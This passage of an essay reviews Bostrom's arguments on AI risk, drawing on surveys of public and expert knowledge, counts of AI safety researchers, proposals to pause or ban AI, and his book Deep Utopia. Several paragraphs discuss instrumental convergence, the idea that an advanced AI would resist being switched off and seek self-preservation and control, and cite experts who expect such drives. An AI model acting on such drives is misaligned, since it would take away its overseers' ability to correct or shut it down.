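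Researchers at Rutgers University tested knowledge more directly. In July and August 2026, they asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Although 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, the average score was 48%. Random guessing would score about 50% if the only choices were "accurate" and "inaccurate". Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge.

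This sample was not random, which calls for some caution. The researchers weighted it to resemble the population, but Roser excluded surveys that anyone can sign up for because their errors can be huge. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample the same question. The Rutgers test also covered AI in general, so a person could fail it and still follow Bostrom's reasoning about goals and off switches. No large public survey seems to have asked people to explain why an advanced AI might be hard to control.

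### What experts know and fear

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that tested whether AI researchers know the argument. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds were from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

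| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it (%) | Know it well or fairly well (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33 | 47 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58 | 23 |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 | 21 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77 | 8 |

Most of the experts had at best heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reason for expecting a machine to resist being switched off. Even fewer knew coherent extrapolated volition, a version of indirect normativity, the approach he preferred to a written list of values. Familiarity with both ideas would probably be lower without the safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Among academics, 70% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

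People can hold an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the meaning of instrumental convergence. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Much of this looks like general approval of caution, without much engagement with Bostrom's reasons for thinking the off switch would fail.

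Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, and some of the results support this. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, against 41% of the rest. But the link between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field gave each participant a short text, either one of three warnings about technology, including an excerpt from Russell on alignment, or a magazine article that left out existential risk. The texts barely changed participants' opinions. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, but the result is evidence against the hope that reading the argument would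 end scepticism.

The survey was small, and only a tenth of those emailed replied. It appeared in February 2025, so researchers may know more now. Later work has mostly measured what experts fear rather than what they know. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The experts rated 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies add no new precautions. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. AI with dangerous capabilities was rated highest, at 21.5%.

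"Catastrophe" in these figures includes a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Humanity has recovered from much worse, so most of the outcomes the experts had in mind would not be existential in Bostrom's sense. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

The largest survey on extinction is still one from 2023, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses for comparison. Its organisers asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Of 2,778 participants, 1,321 answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a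 former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed that the existential danger was real. If others refused for the same reason, the answers would lean towards worry. The results certainly depend on who is asked. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it started.

The public may now be more worried about AI than the experts are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters thought large-scale risks to society both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. In 2014 Bostrom was trying to alarm both groups, which were then fairly calm. He has had more success with the public, though the experts have to solve the technical problem.

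### How many people are working on it

The best-known recent count of people working on AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many full-time staff each had. His total was about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in other work such as governance, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical group grew faster, as one might expect after a year in which governments took up the subject.

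MIRI had counted about five technical researchers in 2014. In a field 120 times as large, one more researcher has a 120th of the effect under the logarithmic rule that Cotton-Barratt defends, and about an eleventh under the square-root rule. McAleese also used a wider definition than MIRI did, so the true growth in work on superintelligence was smaller. Still, the field is now too large for anyone to say, as Bostrom could in 2015, that three more people would transform it.

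The field remains tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable. According to Bloomberg, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned as of March 2026 to spend a combined $650 billion as companies raced to deploy the technology. At a generous $1 million each per year, McAleese's 1,100 people would cost $1.1 billion, which is less than 1% of the four companies' annual spending even if the $650 billion were spread over five years. The gap in staff is smaller, because much of the companies' money goes on buildings and chips.

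For Bostrom's argument, neglect should be measured by how much safety research has already been done, not by this ratio, because that mainly determines what the next safety researcher can achieve. Spending on capabilities matters less directly, by bringing superintelligence closer and leaving less time to finish the work on control. Someone who expects that time to be short could accept every number above and still think 1,100 people far too few.

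Public worry has also turned into policy more slowly than the polls might suggest. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked what the companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. But people who support these measures in a poll may not vote on them. AI is now an issue in American elections largely because of data centres, and Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Ortutay and Sanders add that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage. Competition holds these leaders and Trump back even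 though they have heard the warning, and the experts in the Delphi study ranked competition and dangerous capabilities as the joint most severe of the 24 risks.

### Whether one worry displaces another

Some critics have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. In 2015, Bostrom had the opposite worry, that discussion of privacy and driverless cars would crowd out discussion of long-term risks. Both he and the critics assumed that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among these problems.

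In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines about either AI as a catastrophic danger, its present effects on society, or its benefits, then rated how much various harms worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

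The samples were large and the researchers assigned the headlines at random, so this is good evidence that reading about extinction does not displace people's other worries. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and a story or debate about extinction can take the place of one about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a few headlines, not years of coverage.

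If concern is not a fixed quantity, neither public worry about present harms nor writing about good outcomes has to reduce worry about superintelligence. Bostrom's argument about marginal value, however, is about how researchers use their working hours, which are limited.

### The kind of awareness the argument needs

Bostrom's remark that there was less need to add to the "concern bucket" holds as long as many people are already worried. Polls have consistently shown since 2023 that many Americans are, so another book meant to frighten general readers would probably add little.

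Bostrom's broader argument is that additional work on AI risk now does less good than it used to, which needs evidence about how many people do that work. McAleese's count supports the claim that the benefit has fallen, but doesn't show by how much. Whether the next researcher should study good outcomes instead depends on how many people already do, and nobody has published a comparable count of them.

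Neither version of the argument requires people to understand the danger, and the evidence about their understanding is the least encouraging. In Field's survey, most experts could not claim to know why a capable machine might resist being switched off, twelve years after Bostrom published the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. Someone as good at explaining concepts as Bostrom might still have done useful work in 2024 by helping people understand the danger, even if they were already alarmed.

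There are also signs that thinking about good outcomes has lagged. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, a larger share than agreed about self-preservation. But when Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the risk to AI welfare, their scale of harms did not include harm to an AI. They told participants to adapt the human rights column instead, which participants found hard, and the researchers left the result out of their main chart.

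## Whether concern about AI can go too far

Bostrom has a second reason for turning away from warnings about AI. He thinks there is a best level of concern, and that society might pass it. Beyond that level, extra warnings could do harm rather than just less and less good. This reason does not depend on how many people work on which problem.

### The best level of concern

In his November 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that in the last year or so he had started to worry that people might "overshoot" as they paid more attention to the risks of AI. The result could be a "permafrost", in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He said this "still seems unlikely, but less unlikely than it did a year ago". He thought people were still slightly less concerned than they should be, and he wanted concern to reach the best level "and stop there".

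Bostrom doubted that they would stop, because "people like to move in herds". He thought AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it. In the longer transcript in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he compares concern to "a big wrecking ball that you can't really control in a fine-grained way". He said that if the attitudes of the public and policymakers kept changing as fast as they had over the previous year, the result within a few years would be something like a permanent ban.

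Someone who thinks concern is too low would normally want to raise it. Bostrom's position makes sense if concern has momentum, because raising it now would then make it overshoot the best level by more later. American opinion has not shown such momentum so far, since the share of people more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023. However, a ban would depend more on politicians and organised campaigns than on public opinion.

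Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, expected society to underreact and overreact to AI at once, taking dramatic steps that help little while neglecting simple ones that would help a lot. Mowshowitz, who quotes Miles's comment in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, adds that the better the response, the less concern society needs. If they are right, Bostrom's worry is a better reason to propose precise policies than to say less about the danger.

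### Why a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which nobody dies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) divided existential risks into four classes, one of which is extinction. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He considered stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction.

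Stagnation loses almost as much as extinction does if the value of a future is proportional to the number of good lives in it. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> more people could live lives of normal length. If humanity's descendants also spread through space and run minds on computers, Bostrom's lower estimate is 10<sup>52</sup> lives. A comfortable civilisation that never got beyond the first figure would contain one life for every 10<sup>36</sup> in the second.

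The argument assumes that value adds up across lives, including those of people who do not yet exist. Bostrom adopted this as a simplification, and many people would reject it. The argument also assumes that a ban on superintelligence would keep humanity from technological maturity. He told UnHerd that all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through superintelligence, but he did not argue there that people could not get most of the way without it, given enough time.

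The ban would also have to last, because a century's delay would take away very little of a future of a billion years. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom recalls finding in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, at least from the impersonal view, which counts the lives of people not yet born. In 2023 he suggested that a ban might last if governments used weaker AI for surveillance, propaganda and censorship, locking in whatever people happened to believe about superintelligence five or ten years later.

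### The order of technologies

Bostrom also told UnHerd that he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology. If people develop advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and then superintelligence, they have to survive three separate dangers. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, he thought, it would handle the other two dangers.

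Bostrom had made this argument twenty years earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk. He reasoned that if superintelligence was feasible, somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to take the risk anyway. By 2023 he took more seriously the possibility that nobody would ever build it.

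Suppose each of the three technologies has a 10% risk of destroying humanity, independent of the others. If AI comes last, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. If AI comes first and removes the other two risks, the chance of survival is 90%. Developing AI first might make it more dangerous, because people would have had less time to prepare, but the odds of survival would still be better unless the risk from AI exceeded 27.1%.

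If AI would be just as dangerous later as it is now, and would remove the other risks, developing it first is always safer, because the risk from AI is the same either way and developing it first avoids the others. So the case for waiting depends on people using the time to make AI safer. In the table, AI's risk stays at 10% if it comes last, and the other assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance of survival if AI comes last | Highest AI risk at which going first still wins |
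|---|---|---|
| Other risks are 10% each; AI removes both | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Other risks are 10% each; AI halves both | 72.9% | 19.2% |
| Other risks are 10% each; AI changes neither | 72.9% | 10% |
| Other risks are 5% each; AI removes both | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| Other risks are 1% each; AI removes both | 88.2% | 11.8% |

The argument weakens quickly if the other technologies are less dangerous than AI. Mowshowitz, in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, agreed that the order matters, but expected it to be decades before nanotechnology or synthetic biology worried him more than nuclear war, unless AI made them more dangerous. He thought current AI was already doing so and would continue to roughly until AGI. A commenter on his post pointed out that people could reduce most of these risks in other ways. Settlements away from Earth, for example, would protect humanity from a pandemic. Only the extra protection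 that AI provides should then count in favour of building it early.

The assumption that haste adds little is harder to defend. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity does not have another decade. If AI's risk is 50% now and the other two risks are 10% each, waiting gives better odds of survival if it would bring AI's risk below about 38%. An optimist who puts today's AI risk at 5% would develop AI first even if waiting could remove that risk completely, because a 95% chance of survival is better than the 81% chance of surviving the other two technologies.

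The example also compares going first with waiting for two whole technological revolutions, so it gives little reason to reject a short pause. If the two 10% risks are spread evenly over fifty years, each year carries a risk of about 0.4%. A one-year pause is then worthwhile if it lowers AI's risk by about 0.4 percentage points. Bostrom himself said that people need time to prepare for AI, and that they should ask which technologies to speed up and which to slow down instead of whether each one is good or bad.

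### Bensinger's and Mowshowitz's replies

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed with Bostrom that never building AGI would be terrible. In 2022 he had written that MIRI's leaders thought it would be the worst catastrophe in history and would lose nearly all of the future's value. But he disagreed with Bostrom about the odds. In posts that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces, he called the risk of overshooting real but thought underreaction "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly".

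Bensinger even expected some overreaction if things go well. When asked for realistic futures in which humanity survives, he usually described ones in which society is too cautious and takes much too long to build AGI. Such a future wastes time and many people's lives, but society can still decide to build AGI. This is a good answer to anyone who treats every sign of excessive caution as a step towards a permanent ban, though it doesn't address Bostrom's claim that a long delay might be impossible to end.

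Mowshowitz doubted that claim. He thought philosophers such as Bostrom too readily expected decisions to become permanent. He put the chance that people never build AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming it is not especially hard to build and civilisation lasts at least a few more decades. He attributed much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Bensinger to how hard each thinks it would be to stop AI. Bensinger thinks it would be very hard, so he wants far more concern about AI to bring about the necessary precautions.

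Mowshowitz also thought that never building AI would be far less tragic than everyone dying. He said he would accept a risk of extinction above 2% rather than give up AI forever, but his limit was far below 50%. If he is comparing expected values, he must value a future without AI at between about half and 98% of a good future with it. Bostrom's arithmetic about 10<sup>52</sup> lives puts that share close to zero.

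This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a campaign lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by two percentage points, but raises the chance of a permanent ban by three. If a ban is as bad as extinction, the campaign does more harm than good. If a future without AI is worth 80% of a good future with it, the extra chance of a ban is only as bad as a 0.6-point increase in the chance of extinction, and the campaign is well worth running. Bensinger would also think it worth running, even though he values a future without AI about as little as Bostrom does, because he would expect the campaign to raise the chance of a ban by less.

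### How a pause might become permanent

By 2026 Bostrom had a more specific account of how a pause could last much longer than anyone intended. He suggests that when the date for launching superintelligence arrives, those in charge might think "not today", then think the same on every new date. Someone who has resolved to swim in cold water may keep putting it off in the same way, because people weigh immediate discomfort much more heavily than later discomfort. The delay could continue even if the decision-makers' preferences were consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades may always suit them, and by then others will have replaced them.

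Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, because someone else would go ahead. He is more worried about a world in which one dominant actor or an international body decides the timing. The danger therefore depends on the kind of pause, and he compares three kinds.

A leading developer could pause by itself until a rival caught up, but in 2026 it was unclear who was ahead, and any lead was a few months at most. A government could impose a longer moratorium. Bostrom thinks this would be less likely to become permanent if officials adopted it for practical reasons than if a political movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He considers a strictly enforced international prohibition the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. If enforcement were loose, the work might move to the least cooperative countries.

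He also lists ways that even a short pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI from civilian companies to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. These harms are all plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are. He also allows that calls for a pause could do good even if they fail, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

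### Proposals to ban, pause or limit AI

Since 2023 several people and organisations have called for what Bostrom feared, or something close to it. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, but that they seem to favour eventually building superintelligence with help from a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses". According to Gioino, Soares said in October 2026 that he could imagine supporting air strikes on foreign data centres that had a real chance of producing superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026), Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control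 AI, also argues for a global ban on AI that could overpower humans.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban is written as temporary, but if the public came to find the idea of superintelligence shameful, that support might never come, however safe the technology became.

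In November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). An order from a Californian court would not bind developers in China, and a court could later lift it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three proposals in the US Congress, none of which was law in early December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and one would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow, but none is a general ban.

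People inside the industry have mostly asked for ways to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option of buying time but did not ask anyone to use it yet. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

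| Proposal | Type | What would end or relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Global ban | No set date |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional ban | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Court-ordered halt | A later court decision |
| Bills in the US Congress | Regulation | Safe models could go ahead |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for a slowdown | Not itself a pause |
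| OpenAI's proposal | Rising limits | Adequate safeguards at each limit |

None of these proposals is for a ban meant to be permanent. The treaty and the conditional ban come closest, because neither would end on a fixed date. They give some support to Bostrom's worry about where a trend might lead, but they are also among the proposals furthest from what AI companies are willing to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in a second essay, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

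Governments can sometimes act faster than this suggests. When the US government banned Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, Shapira thought its reasons were foolish but welcomed the ban as proof that people can pause AI. But the ban is weak evidence for a permafrost, because Anthropic had a newer Fable model on the market by November, and stopping one company's product is much easier than stopping research everywhere forever.

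Bostrom himself supports a brief pause. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, reports that he thought a short, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but doubted that competing companies and countries would agree to one voluntarily. Fearing a permanent ban is consistent with doubting that people can manage even a short pause, although Mowshowitz complained in 2023 of getting "whiplash" from hearing both claims. Competition may make a pause unlikely at present, and an agreement strong enough to end that competition might also be able to keep AI from ever being built.

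Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would take that risk. He wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. Lifland argues that making the danger very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably needs an international agreement. Bostrom prefers a pause of months or a few years, which would let people avoid the kind of agreement he most fears if it is long enough to make superintelligence safe. But if Lifland is right, they may have to choose between a pause that is too short and one that might never end.

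## What Bostrom studies when he studies good outcomes

*Deep Utopia* is mostly about the problem of what people would have left to live for if AI could do everything better than they can. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia", and that some of the consequences of solving everything are disconcerting, at least at first sight. He is optimistic in the end, but he thinks a good life in such a world would be very different from the lives people know now, and that people might have to give up some of their values to live it.

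In the book, Bostrom assumes that AI is safe, government is good and people treat digital minds well. This lets him isolate the question of whether life would still be empty when wealth is plentiful and nobody oppresses anyone. If it would, bad engineering and bad politics cannot be the cause.

In a 2024 review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton quotes Bostrom comparing the exercise to "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions reveal what our values are made of. In ordinary life, several values usually come together. A parent who cooks dinner enjoys the cooking, feeds the children and feels needed. If a machine cooks better for free, the parent's cooking may still be enjoyable but no longer useful, and the parent can ask which of the two mattered.

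### The solved world

Bostrom imagines a *solved world* with mature technology and good government. Nobody there needs human effort for any practical end, a condition he calls *post-instrumentality*. Today people do most things as a means to something else, such as brushing their teeth to keep them healthy or working to pay the rent. Bostrom compared these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, because they give a person's life its shape, and wondered whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs". According to his page for the book, he also assumes that human nature would be "entirely malleable", so people could change their own moods and desires as easily as their surroundings.

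A solved world would not give everyone what they want. Two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht cannot both have it, however rich the world becomes. But Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that wanting more would not give people a reason to work, because nobody would pay humans for work that AI could do better and more cheaply. He expects close to full unemployment, with some exceptions.

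Bostrom calls the loss of paid work *shallow redundancy* and considers it the easier problem. Keynes expected that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people now work about 25% less and have used most of the gain to consume more, partly to keep up with their neighbours. They have also taken some of it as longer childhoods, holidays and retirements, so living without a job is already normal at some ages. Bostrom proposes a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through interests such as art, sport, nature, conversation and spirituality. Hammerton found this part persuasive, and it would be useful even if AI replaced a large share of jobs rather than all of them.

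*Deep redundancy* means that leisure and self-improvement lose their practical purpose too. Someone without a job might still exercise to get fit or study to learn a language. In Bostrom's examples, tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, and AI could edit the brain to add knowledge and skills. People could still go running, but they would no longer need to. Helping a friend through a bad week might also become unnecessary if an AI companion could do it better.

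These technologies go far beyond machines that can do office work. Society could face shallow redundancy long before deep redundancy, although Bostrom thinks a solved world might follow superintelligence fairly quickly. Most of the book is about deep redundancy, and Hammerton expects many readers to consider it a low priority for now.

### What would still be worth having

Bostrom starts from nothing and adds one kind of value at a time. He leaves out the end of disease, poverty and other suffering, for animals as well as people, though he thinks this alone might be reason enough to want such a world.

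Bostrom begins with pleasure. He thinks many people who dismiss a life of engineered bliss would change their minds if they could sample it. They tend to dismiss it because they picture drug addicts. He called pleasure intellectually uninteresting but said it might be the most important single thing. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could stop the inquiry here, since a solved world would have plenty of it.

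Bostrom next considers what he calls "experience texture", the content of an experience as opposed to how good it feels. A person with enhanced senses and intellect could take pleasure in beauty, in understanding a difficult truth or in admiring goodness. He notes that some traditional ideas of heaven are similar, because in them the blessed feel love and joy from contemplating God.

Someone who lived a very long time might run out of interesting things to think about. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, quotes Bostrom's answer that some values run out and others renew themselves. A person might learn all they can from Shakespeare in a few decades, but their 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. This answer addresses the fear of running out of pleasant activities better than the fear of running out of discoveries.

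A life of blissful contemplation is still passive, so Bostrom adds activity that is valuable for its own sake, even if nobody needs the result. But most activities need a goal, and in a solved world a machine could reach almost any goal faster than a person could. He therefore also adds *artificial purpose*, a goal that people adopt to have something to pursue.

His example is golf, where the goal is to get a ball into 18 holes in turn using only a club. Picking the ball up and dropping it into each hole would not count, because the restriction is part of the goal. For the same reason, a robot that could place the ball perfectly would be no use to the golfer. People in a solved world could set themselves all kinds of goals that rule out help from AI, and would then have to use their own skill and effort.

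Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter could lift in two years, and the contest would lose its excitement. If people had artificial bodies, whoever had the best body would win. These problems are serious for professional sport but less so for weekend golfers, who already know they will never be champions. Players could also agree not to calculate the forecast and to compete in similar bodies, which would just be more rules about permitted means. The resulting purposes would still be artificial, and some people want to do things that really need doing.

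Bostrom's last addition is purpose that comes from other people. Suppose A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wants A to do something personally rather than hand it to a machine. A then has a real reason to act, because nobody else can give B what B wants. Greenberg's example was a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple want their friend's own thoughts.

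Bostrom admits the case of A and B is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common. Many traditions continue only if people take part themselves, so a family that built robots to perform its rituals would not be continuing the tradition. Alexander found some of this "gimmicky", especially the version in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest.

Whether A's purpose is real seems to depend on why B has the wish. If B adopted it only to give A something to do, A's task is almost as artificial as golf. If B would have wanted it anyway, A's purpose is as real as many purposes people have now. However, people in a solved world could also edit their own desires, so B could easily stop wanting the speech. B might also come to prefer an AI friend. Bostrom suspects that the common view that human company is better may be partly a generational habit, but he does not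 settle the question. Purposes that other people provide would last only as long as people keep wanting things from one another.

### Meaning and quiet values

A life could contain all of this and still lack meaning on some theories. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Nobody can do that if human effort makes no difference. Hammerton reports that Bostrom accepts this as a consequence of Metz's theory, then asks why it should not be enough to love and appreciate the good. People in a solved world would have better opportunities for that than people do today. Bostrom also offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which allows a life to have meaning without producing value. Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration, but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend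 it against its rivals.

Bostrom also thinks there may be many *quiet values*, his term for values that people now barely notice. He told Clearer Thinking that injustice, pain and the need to earn a living take up most of people's attention and hide these values, much as the sun's brightness hides the stars during the day. If those problems were gone, it would make sense to care more about subtler things, such as honouring ancestors, upholding traditions or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks lives might become more like works of art, in which it matters who did something and how, as well as what they produced.

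Nobody has lived in a world without pressing needs, so this is hard to check. People with ample leisure today are imperfect evidence, and Bostrom says that having things too easy can cause boredom, lethargy and a lack of purpose. He could answer that these people still live in a society organised around work, and have had little help in learning to live well without it. Many people already care about the quiet values he names. It is much less certain that these values could occupy most of a person's life, or that there are others we have not yet noticed.

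### Reviews of *Deep Utopia*

The book is a series of lectures that an older Bostrom gives over one week, while students interrupt and a dean cuts one lecture short. It also contains letters about a fox who wants to improve the world and a story about a rich man who leaves his fortune to his space heater. Kirkus Reviews chose it as one of the best books of 2024, according to Bostrom's current book page. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) called it "admirably unique, bonkers and daring" and especially praised the heater story, but objected that Bostrom had jammed four or five books into one and that readers "don't go home with anything".

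Other reviewers also wanted a conclusion. Hammerton, who enjoyed most of the book's playfulness, thought it needed a conventional ending to explain what the discussion had achieved. His more serious complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one kind of value against another. Bostrom suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but nobody can tell whether they would without a way to compare them. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he designed the book as an experience to help readers think for themselves, not as an argument for a thesis. That is a fair reason not to prescribe an answer, but people who have to choose between futures will still need a way to compare the values he lists.

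In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Bostrom had asked what people much like himself would want, meaning left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. The book has little about honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars. Hanson thinks people in the distant future are unlikely to share Bostrom's concerns, because cultures have changed greatly within a few centuries. Some of the desires Hanson mentions, such as conquest, need losers, so no world could satisfy them for everyone. Leaving out the desire for many descendants is harder to excuse, because it has mattered to so many people.

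Hanson also thought it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in full control of such a world for long. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, found the solved world implausible because solving one problem has always revealed new ones. He prefers a "protopia", a very good world that gets slightly better every day. These objections make the thought experiment's results less useful for planning, though they do not refute it. If some problems always remain, people will keep some real purposes, and deep redundancy will never be complete.

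Alexander was sympathetic, but wanted fiction set in a solved world. He thought a good test of the idea would be whether someone could write a story about its inhabitants that readers recognised as happy and meaningful. After finishing the book, he was not sure he could write one. He most liked a few brief references to zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. He asked whether the law should allow such a zone if climbers had no way to call for rescue, and suggested that politics might be another source of meaning, since people would still have to settle questions like that one. This seems a more solid source of purpose than the arrangement between A and B, at least if people do not leave such decisions to AI.

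### Digital minds, cosmic norms and the ownership of AGI

*Deep Utopia* sets aside digital minds and governance, but Bostrom has written about both elsewhere. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that people should begin to work out how humans and digital minds could live together on terms that both could broadly accept. Its main moral claim is that if an AI has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, society and the AI's creators have a duty to consider its welfare. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon.

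This would not mean treating digital minds and humans identically. People could copy a digital mind cheaply, so under one person, one vote, anyone who could mass-produce loyal minds could win every election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to change that rule or regulate the copying. For current systems they recommend smaller steps, such as storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AIs later, which might cost about 0.1% as much as running them. In 2023 they thought it was too early to call for government regulation.

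Digital minds might also have stronger claims than people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discussed minds that could benefit far more than a human from the same resources. A total utilitarian, who judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, might want to give such minds everything. *Propositions* suggests giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The total utilitarian then gets about 99.99% of the best possible outcome. Humans might get more than 90% of what they want, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a tiny share would be enormous.

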